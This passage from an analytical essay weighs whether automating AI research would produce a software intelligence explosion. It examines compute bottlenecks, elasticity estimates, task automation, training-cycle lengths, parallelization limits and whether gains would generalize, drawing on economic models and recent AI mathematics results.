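Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Naam estimates the strength of the loop from current data, while Forethought asks what would happen after full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later simulation, explicitly starts after AI has automated AI research and sets research labour proportional to the level of the software. On this view, the loop should be expected to be weak today.

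Both sides agree that the loop is currently too weak. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, write that the productivity gains from automation haven't yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Cunningham and colleagues avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people who mean different things by it can argue about whether it has begun even when they agree on the facts.

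But Naam doesn't think full automation would be enough to make the loop run away, so his doubts aren't only about timing. His argument that steady progress takes exponentially more resources would apply to AI researchers as well as human ones. How damaging it is depends on what he measures. He relies partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one measure of model capability. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds 10 points to such an index. Every 10 points then takes ten times the resources of the last 10, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. But if each 10 points also cuts the resources needed for a given piece of research to a tenth, research output has grown as fast as the input, and the loop breaks even.

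Chess ratings caused the same problem with units for Thorstad. Naam could still be right, since a model with 10 more points may do AI research hardly any faster. Forethought's efficiency measure has the opposite bias, because it counts every saving as additional researchers and assumes they are useful.

Naam addressed that assumption in October in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). He doubts that huge numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. In the equation, this is a claim that *λ* is small. A low *λ* slows any acceleration, as the 44-month case in the table shows, and if *β* doesn't fall too, *r* drops below 1. The "groupthink factory" objection to duplicated researchers also implies a small *λ*.

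The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects the opposite. AI recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, is full of easy discoveries that people have missed, and that AI can make them through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. If so, ideas may become easier to find for a while once AI starts looking. But the overlooked ideas can run out, so the result could as easily be a one-off speed-up as a lasting acceleration.

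Naam's observation that progress wasn't accelerating now looks weaker than the rest of his case. METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, guessed that AI was responsible for most of the doubling in the company's pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads that assessment as showing no strong diminishing returns so far. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find an acceleration, but they find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

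Garicano and Imas are probably right about that, but it doesn't show that premise 2 is false. The research needed rose with every doubling in both of Eth and Davidson's toy cases, including the one that exploded. Premise 2 fails only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, and the central estimates for most fields suggest that it doesn't. Those estimates make the premise more likely true than false as long as computing power keeps growing alongside research labour. If the stock of chips is fixed, Eth and Davidson's own range puts the odds close to even.

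## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop

Premise 3 is that a fixed stock of chips wouldn't stop a software intelligence explosion. The premise is doubtful because AI research depends heavily on experiments. No theory reliably predicts whether a new design or a new mixture of data will improve a model, so researchers have to train a model to find out.

A company that doubles its automated researchers gets more ideas and more code, but no more chips to test them on. It may have fewer chips for testing, since automated researchers run on chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI presumably thought the extra labour was worth more than the experiments it displaced, but losing an experiment matters more as experiments become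 scarcer.

### How easily labour can replace chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If labour (*L*) and experiment compute (*K*) have equal weight, the standard formula for research output is

output = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, all the exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

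output = 1 / (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*)

Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, so output is 1. Doubling labour raises output to 1.33, and multiplying labour by ten raises it to 1.82. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/*L* shrinks toward zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so no amount of labour can more than double research output while compute stays fixed.

The table shows how many times output rises for other values of σ, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

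| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Any value of σ below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be very high. At 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research 17 times as productive. Showing that σ is below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration from extra labour, but not necessarily a very large speed-up.

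Chan and colleagues argue that automated labour could matter a great deal, because progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers. That seems right, but it tells us little about what extra researchers would achieve. The lower σ is, the more output falls when researchers are lost and the less it rises when they are added. With σ at 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth reduces output by 82%, while multiplying labour by ten raises it by only 82%. With σ at 2, the same cut reduces output by just 57%.

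### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, and worked out what each value would mean for a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that *r*, the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so with equal weights on labour and compute *r* would have to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

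Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage (*w*), the price of computing (*p*) and the computing power used for research. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest combination of staff and chips for the research they want to do, which leads to the equation

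ln(*K*/*L*) = constant + σ × ln(*w*/*p*)

If chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy many more chips per employee. If the relative price of computing halves, a company would use 1.4 times as much computing power per employee with σ at 0.5, and four times as much with σ at 2.

The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes. On this estimate, scarce chips would not stop the loop.

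Whitfill and Wu then tried an alternative in which the useful input is the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs. They measured this number by dividing research compute by training compute. Each such experiment needs more compute as training runs grow. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

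An invented example shows how the same spending can support both conclusions. Suppose that computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a hundred times larger, so that a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Over the same years, the company spends a growing share of its budget on computing. Measured in raw computing power, it is buying much more of something that got cheaper, which suggests that chips easily replace staff. But if we count full-sized experiments instead, the company is spending a larger share of its budget on something that got more expensive, which suggests that it can't do without those experiments.

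The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but assuming it was constant implies that the number of full-sized experiments never changed. The second calculation holds training compute fixed, which also fixes research compute, so its estimate of σ depends entirely on how the number of employees varied with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

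The baseline has better data behind it, but it isn't secure either. If only raw computing power mattered, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate so much. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the baseline σ fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but it is below the dividing line of 1. With equal weights, it would cap research output at roughly 300 times the starting level.

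Both versions also rely on a formula that assumes chips and labour can replace each other equally well in either direction, however much the ratio between them changes. Between 2014 and 2024, chips got cheaper relative to people, and companies used more chips per employee. Full automation would do the opposite, making labour abundant and leaving chips scarce. Saving researchers' time by running more experiments doesn't show that a company could manage with fewer experiments by hiring a thousand times as many researchers.

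Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They want AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Anthropic has begun to publish how it allocates its computing power, which should replace some of the guesses.

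### Improvements that pay off only in large training runs

The alternative version of Whitfill and Wu's model is more plausible if researchers can learn little about large models from small experiments. Some improvements do help a lot in a large training run and hardly at all in a small one.

A study by Anson Ho and others estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for these gains in small models. They removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, the improvements they tested made training about 8 times as efficient. Even after adding published estimates for other improvements,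 they could account for a gain of less than 100 times.

They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, by training both at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended this trend to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers had made training 352 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data contributed another factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

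The estimates for 2023 are a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023. Still, it suggests that much of the rapid progress in software depended on the growing supply of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what this could mean for an explosion. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, then

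capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *T* is fixed at 10. Improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100. Improving them from 10 to 1,000 leaves it at 100, because the chips can't make use of the better algorithms. Under this formula, even millions of brilliant automated researchers couldn't raise capability above 100 by improving the algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues add that limited compute could prevent discoveries. If an idea helps only in a very large training run, it may look useless in every test a company has the compute to run.

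However, a fixed stock of chips can still be large. An AI company today can do far larger training runs than those of 2023, so any undiscovered improvements that help at today's scale are still available to it. The objection applies only to improvements that need even larger runs, and nobody knows what share of future progress they make up.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such algorithms make an explosion less likely, but expects the effect to be small. In his invented example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone who measured progress over the years in which training runs grew that much would credit the algorithm with gains that came partly from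 the chips. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, when training runs have had little time to grow, and that their figures therefore contain little of this error. That may be true, but nobody outside the companies can check unless they publish those figures. Most public estimates of *r* cover much longer periods, so his reply doesn't apply to them.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If the supply of new chips stopped, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that do more with small runs, as some university laboratories already do.

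There is some evidence that software can improve at a fixed small scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested publicly available training methods and collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, all with the same small amount of computation. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than twice as efficient each year. That is slower than the common estimate of a threefold yearly improvement, but still substantial. However, the researchers behind these improvements had more and more chips over this period, so although the experiment shows that the improvements work with little computation, it doesn't show that anyone could have found them with so little.

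### What small experiments can reveal

If experiments a thousandth the size of a full training run gave reliable answers, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized run. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage, however large, doesn't change the condition for an explosion. It speeds up research only once. To get around a fixed supply of chips for long, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, learning from experiments a ten-thousandth of full size, then a hundred-thousandth, and so on.

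Automated researchers might manage this for a while, because designing and interpreting experiments takes labour, and they would have plenty of it. The work of Gundlach and colleagues is encouraging, because they could see the transformer's growing advantage in tiny models by comparing several sizes. But they already knew that the transformer had succeeded, while a company would have to pick the next such design out of thousands of candidates.

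Extrapolating from small experiments can go wrong. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and others published a rule for dividing computation between model size and data, based partly on experiments with small models. Developers who followed it would put too little of their computation into data, and another team corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 3.7 is how many times more computation developers would have needed for the same result if they had followed the earlier rule at the scale of 2023. An error of that size wouldn't stop progress, but a company that relied on ever smaller experiments would risk more errors like it.

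### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Eth and Davidson argue that a shortage of chips can be offset by better algorithms, which reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more and more experiments. Whitfill and Wu reply in a footnote that greater efficiency helps experiments and the largest training runs equally, so the number of full-sized experiments a company can run stays the same.

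Which side is right depends on how the company uses its gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better software lets a company reach the same level of capability with less computation, or a higher level with the same computation. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power for experiments and trains its best model with 50, so it can run two full-sized experiments. Then a discovery doubles training efficiency. If the company uses it to train a better model with 50 units, it can still run only two full-sized experiments. If it trains an equally good model with 25 units, it can run four, but its best model hasn't improved.

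The efficiency reply therefore works only if the company gives up some improvement in its models. That could still be worthwhile for a time. If the models also needed less computing power to run, the company could have both more AI researchers and more experiments, and chips would no longer hold it back. But the researchers would be no more capable than before, which makes this a poor route to superintelligence. Smaller training runs would also lose some of the benefit of algorithms that work best at large scale. A company would probably split the efficiency gains between improving its models and saving computing power, so its models would improve more slowly than estimates that ignore the chip shortage suggest.

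Whitfill and Wu's objection is also weaker if experiments needn't be close to full size. Full-sized experiments used more and more computing power throughout the years in the data, but on a fixed stock of chips, the largest training runs would eventually stop growing, and so would these experiments. The chips could then run a constant number of them. Even so, if σ really is near zero, a constant number isn't enough for progress to accelerate.

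### Advances that need few experiments

Some improvements hardly need large experiments. If an engineer rewrites the code that carries out a calculation on a chip, a short test shows whether the new version gives the same answer faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work like this, where checking takes little computing power, and less with new model designs. But such improvements may run out quickly.

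In one test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors, whose work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, continued to get much better returns as spending rose. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may do better. But experiments on NanoGPT need little computing power, so a shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation for the plateau. The agents seem to have run out of good ideas, which would be a problem even with unlimited computing power.

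### Kaplan's statement and the supply of chips

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold in California's and New York's frontier AI laws. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on his statement.

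This is good evidence that better models don't always need much larger training runs, so useful experiments may not have to keep growing as fast as they did before 2024. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data all use a lot of it. Both can be true, because better algorithms can be the main reason models improve while chips are what a company most needs to find them. Anthropic was adding chips as its algorithms improved, so we can't tell from its success, or from the doubling of its pace that METR found, what it could have done without the extra chips.

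In practice, a company with millions of automated researchers would probably try to get more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, out of about 16 million in the world. If they somehow acquired all the others, they would have at least four times as many. With σ at 0.5, four times as much experiment compute would raise the ceiling on research output from 2 times the original level to 8 times. Growth that relied on extra chips would not strictly be a software intelligence explosion, but the difference would matter little to the people affected.

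In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that an intelligence explosion would come about a year later if AI companies could use no more than 15% of their computing power for research on AI capabilities from January 2027. Their forecast assumes that an explosion is coming, so it isn't evidence that one would happen despite a shortage of chips. A delay of this kind is plausible if σ is close to 1. But the companies' past spending doesn't rule out a σ close to zero, in which case extra labour would barely speed up research until more chips arrived.

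## Tasks and waiting times that automation may not remove

Even a company with plenty of chips would have to wait for people to do the tasks that AI can't, and for training runs that last months. Premise 4 is that neither delay would stop an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold AI research back. Most of the debate is therefore about mathematical models.

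### When the slowest tasks limit the rest

Amdahl's law limits any speed-up that leaves a fixed share of the work untouched. But that share may shrink, and the faster it does, the faster the limit rises. If AI took over half of the remaining human work every year, the limit would double every year.

Tasks are complements when more of one can't make up for too little of another. A team with a hundred times as much code still needs someone to decide which experiments to run. According to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

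Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI applies this idea to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed. Better software then increases both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of AI labour that the chips can supply for those tasks. People concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do.

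If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, his formula for research output becomes

output = 1 / (*a*²/*X* + (1 − *a*)²/*L*)

where *a* is the share of tasks AI can do, *X* is AI labour and *L* is human labour. The formula applies until AI labour is so thinly spread that people do better to help with the automated tasks too. From then on, output is just *X* + *L*. The table shows output compared with what the human researchers would produce alone.

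| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, adding more AI researchers soon makes almost no difference. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% also makes almost no difference if AI labour is only ten times human labour, because the same AI labour has to be spread over more tasks.

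Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles both the AI labour that the chips supply and the ceiling in the last column. In the notation of the growth equation, where *λ* measures how much extra labour helps and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find, the two conditions are

*λη* > *β* and *λμ* > (1 − σ)*β*

Here a 1% improvement in software raises AI labour by *η*% and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by *μ*%. If either condition fails, growth eventually stops accelerating, even if the other holds by a wide margin.

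In this model, progress can accelerate indefinitely even though people always keep some of the tasks. Premise 4 therefore requires the human share of tasks to keep falling, but not to reach zero. If people kept 5% of tasks forever, acceleration would end, though possibly after an enormous speed-up. Output could never exceed 400 times its original level, or 20 times if tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all.

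### What recent trends imply

Tadepalli estimates both conditions from recent data. He pools four sources and finds that the work AI can do with a given amount of computation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. That makes the return on efficiency 1.07, barely above the break-even value of 1.

The share of tasks AI can do is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that rates how much of each one AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, but he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power, so a doubling would take about 285 days with a fixed stock of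 chips. Even so, he estimates the return on capability at 3.45, well above 1.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within plausible ranges. The capability condition held in 85% of the simulations, the efficiency condition in 56%, and both in 49%. He warns that the data are too poor to treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion. One of his four sources on efficiency, Gundlach and colleagues, implies that efficiency grows by only about 9% a year if we count just the improvements that help equally at every scale. That figure alone would put the return on efficiency at about 0.1.

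These results suggest that leftover human tasks are a smaller obstacle than the slow growth of AI labour. But the estimate of 3.45 for the return on capability is based on the assumption that tasks differ only in how long they take a skilled person. The work that AI companies still leave to people is largely choosing problems and judging results, which may be hard for reasons that have little to do with length. METR's tasks mostly have clear goals, so time horizons could keep doubling while AI took over little of this work. The true return would then be lower, perhaps much lower.

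The model could also underestimate the chance of an intelligence explosion. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task, so it leaves out explosions driven by superhuman judgement.

### Several research fields at once

Tasks that remain unautomated in one field matter less if progress in other fields can compensate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

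Links between fields can sustain progress that would fade in either field alone. As an invented example, imagine that each improvement in software leads to 0.7 of another in software and 0.4 of one in chips, while each improvement in chips leads to 0.7 of another in chips and 0.4 of one in software. Without the links, progress in either field would shrink from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. With them, each field gains 0.7 from itself and 0.4 from the other, so progress in both grows from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21. Burtsev similarly finds that when companies share their improvements, the industry as a whole can sustain the loop even if no company could do so alone.

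In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of research in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They also conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

The simulation shows that an explosion could happen while people still do most of the research outside software. It assumes that software research itself has no leftover tasks, so it doesn't show that such tasks would be harmless. The simulated explosion also depends on feedback from other fields and from economic growth, so it isn't a software intelligence explosion. The more general conclusion does cover leftover tasks, but it depends on how fast "fast enough" is. Chan and colleagues accept it only as a claim about what could happen in principle.

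### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter cycles

The growth equation treats self-improvement as continuous, so that a better algorithm immediately makes every AI researcher more capable. In practice, a company often has to train a new model first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University works out what happens when improvement comes in steps, each taking some generation time.

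Ability can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many steps fit before that date. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Ability can stay finite on every date even if each step is shorter than the last. If the steps took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, about 12,000 would fit into the first ten years, but the total time would still grow without limit.

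The size of each gain in ability hardly affects whether ability can become infinite by a fixed date. If generation time shrinks fast enough, this can happen even when each gain is smaller than the last, as long as the gains add up without limit. It can't happen if generation time always stays above some minimum greater than zero, however large the gains are.

Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose ability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. It would increase about 310-fold in the first year, and the growth rate would keep rising, but ability would never become infinite. This kind of growth looks impossible in the continuous equations economists usually use. Ord argues that we should expect it if research ability feeds back strongly and the cycle has a minimum length.

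### A fixed three-month cycle

The longest training runs now take three months or more, so suppose that every round of self-improvement takes exactly three months and that the gain in each round is proportional to the square of current ability, as in Bostrom's equation with falling recalcitrance. Ability starts at 1 and rises by 10% in the first round. At an ability of 5, one round would raise it by 50%. The table compares this with the continuous version of the same equation.

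| Months from the start | Continuous improvement | Improvement every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 27 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 30 | Infinite | 6.1 |
| 36 | – | 20 |
| 42 | – | 398 |
| 45 | – | 16,000 |

With the fixed cycle, ability has improved sixfold by month 30 instead of becoming infinite, but it passes 16,000 by month 45. A long training run alone would therefore not keep progress at a manageable pace.

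The last rows are hard to believe, however. Between months 42 and 45, a single round would make AI about 40 times as capable. The company would have to combine all the changes needed for that gain without training a full-sized model in between to check them. Small experiments could replace only some of those checks.

A limit on how much each round can achieve is more plausible. If ability at most doubled every three months, it would grow 16-fold a year, which is very fast but only exponential. Ord finds a similar pattern plausible, in which growth would first speed up as automation shortened the cycle, then continue at a high but steady rate once the cycle could get no shorter, and finally slow as AI approached some limit.

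A minimum cycle time would eventually stop progress from accelerating, but progress could already be very fast by then. Suppose the first cycle takes six months, each later one is 20% shorter, and none can take less than a month. If ability doubles in every cycle, the acceleration lasts about 26 months, by which time ability has grown 512-fold. Ability then grows 4,096-fold a year until something else stops it.

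### How many researchers can work at once

A cycle takes time partly because workers can't do all of its steps at once. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, develops this point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No matter how many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, installing and testing changes.

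AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in training have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't remove those waits. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit their improvements together.

The growth equation allows for some of this through *λ*, but it puts no ceiling on the speed of progress. If *λ* is 0.5, a millionfold increase in labour makes progress a thousand times as fast, and a trillionfold increase makes it a million times as fast. Trammell considers this implausible. He argues that the tools available at any given time limit how much research can usefully be done in parallel. Beyond that limit, extra researchers add nothing until someone develops better tools for dividing and coordinating the work.

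With such a ceiling, returns to research effort (*r*) above 1 are still necessary for a software intelligence explosion, but may no longer be sufficient. Suppose *r* is 1.4 and a company already has more AI researchers than it can use. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of software quality raises the ceiling by more than 64%. If the ceiling rises by 80%, there is still an explosion, but a slower one than the equation predicts. If it rises by exactly 64%, progress settles at a steady rate.

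Trammell nevertheless thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything an earlier copy knew, without years of education, and copies can share code and experimental records. He expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

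Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when adding more stops helping. Until someone does this, his argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate from thousands of researchers to millions. Chan and colleagues concede that researchers have checked the growth equation only against growth of a few per cent a year. But a company could speed up a great deal before reaching the ceiling, and the initial jump in coordination might be enough for a year or two of dramatic progress.

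### Getting round long training runs

A company can avoid the wait by continuing to improve the same model after its initial training. It can give the model further training on particular skills, or better tools and instructions, much faster than it can train a replacement. It can also make the model cheaper to run, which immediately lets it run more copies as AI researchers.

Ord doubts that the fastest of these loops would go far on their own. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Further training has more potential because it changes the model. Chan and colleagues list it as a possible workaround, but say it is unclear how far it can go.

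Starting a new training run every month would give the company a new model each month, but it wouldn't shorten the generation time. An idea that had to go in at the start of a run would still take three months to reach a finished model.

More efficient training could shorten training runs if the company doesn't use the whole gain to make better models. If training becomes four times as efficient, the company can train for six weeks instead of three months and still have the equivalent of twice as much computing power. If it split the same gain this way every round, the runs would take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into six months.

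In practice, the sequence couldn't continue indefinitely. After five such rounds, a run would last about three days, and researchers would have to find another fourfold gain in that time, with far fewer experiments than they could do in three months. Some calculations also have to happen in order, which would set a minimum length for a run. Still, the example shows that retraining needn't prevent acceleration as long as efficiency keeps improving.

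Tom Davidson reaches the same tentative conclusion in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In his simple models, if training takes three months when AI first automates all AI research, the explosion is unlikely to run its full course within ten months. That becomes much more plausible if companies have already cut training runs to a month or less. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note, and it focuses more on delay than on whether AI could find the necessary efficiency gains.

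### Danger without infinite growth

Ord doesn't think his result makes self-improvement safe. He thinks even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers as an accelerating one.

Such a speed-up is also much easier to reconcile with leftover tasks and delays. If people needed 5% of a project's original time to set its direction, the project could still run ten times as fast, with that work taking up half of the shortened time. With a three-month cycle, each new model would have to bring two and a half years' worth of progress, which is a large step but far more believable than a 40-fold gain in one round.

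Long cycles could make fast progress more dangerous in one way. Ord warns that with larger jumps between models, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. If a company released four models a year, each two and a half years ahead of the last, everyone else would have three months to find out what the newest one could do before the next came out.

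## Whether better AI research would yield general superintelligence

Premise 5 is that the loop of AI improving AI would produce general superintelligence. Even if AI takes over all of AI research and progress keeps speeding up, the result could still be a system that is very good at improving AI but would run a hospital badly. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it is superhuman in general.

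Some forecasters expect AI to match experts in other fields soon after it matches the best AI researchers. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio cites, predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Even this forecast allows about three years between the two, and matching the best experts would still fall short of superintelligence.

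### Why training works best where answers are easy to check

Models have learned most of what they know by imitating internet text and experts' demonstrations. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to give useful demonstrations to a model that is better than they are. To go far beyond human level, a model has to make its own attempts and learn which ones work.

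In code and mathematics, a computer can judge an attempt within minutes, cheaply and almost always correctly. In other fields, judging an attempt takes longer and the result depends partly on luck. If one way of doing a job succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, a learner needs about 200 trials of each to be reasonably sure which is better. If each trial takes a minute, as a software test might, all 400 take less than seven hours. If each trial means appointing a manager and checking how the company is doing a year later, the learner needs a year and 400 similar companies.

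Biology is somewhere in between, since laboratories can repeat experiments but can't make cells grow much faster. Politics is harder, because nobody can rerun an election with a different policy, and data can't settle disagreements about what a good outcome would be.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when its answers are easy to check. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had solved a somewhat famous problem. That summer an Anthropic employee used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials from 1939, according to IBM. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released more than 700 results at once in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician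 at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. It does so through a claim about the zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero. Anthropic had already set an unreleased version of Claude to work on the hypothesis that summer. Claude did not prove it, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that the problem had needed a real new idea, which this result seemed to provide. The result therefore makes it hard to argue that AI only recombines known methods.

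Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. People then only have to confirm that the final theorem is the one they wanted. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its library endorsed the proof the day after its release.

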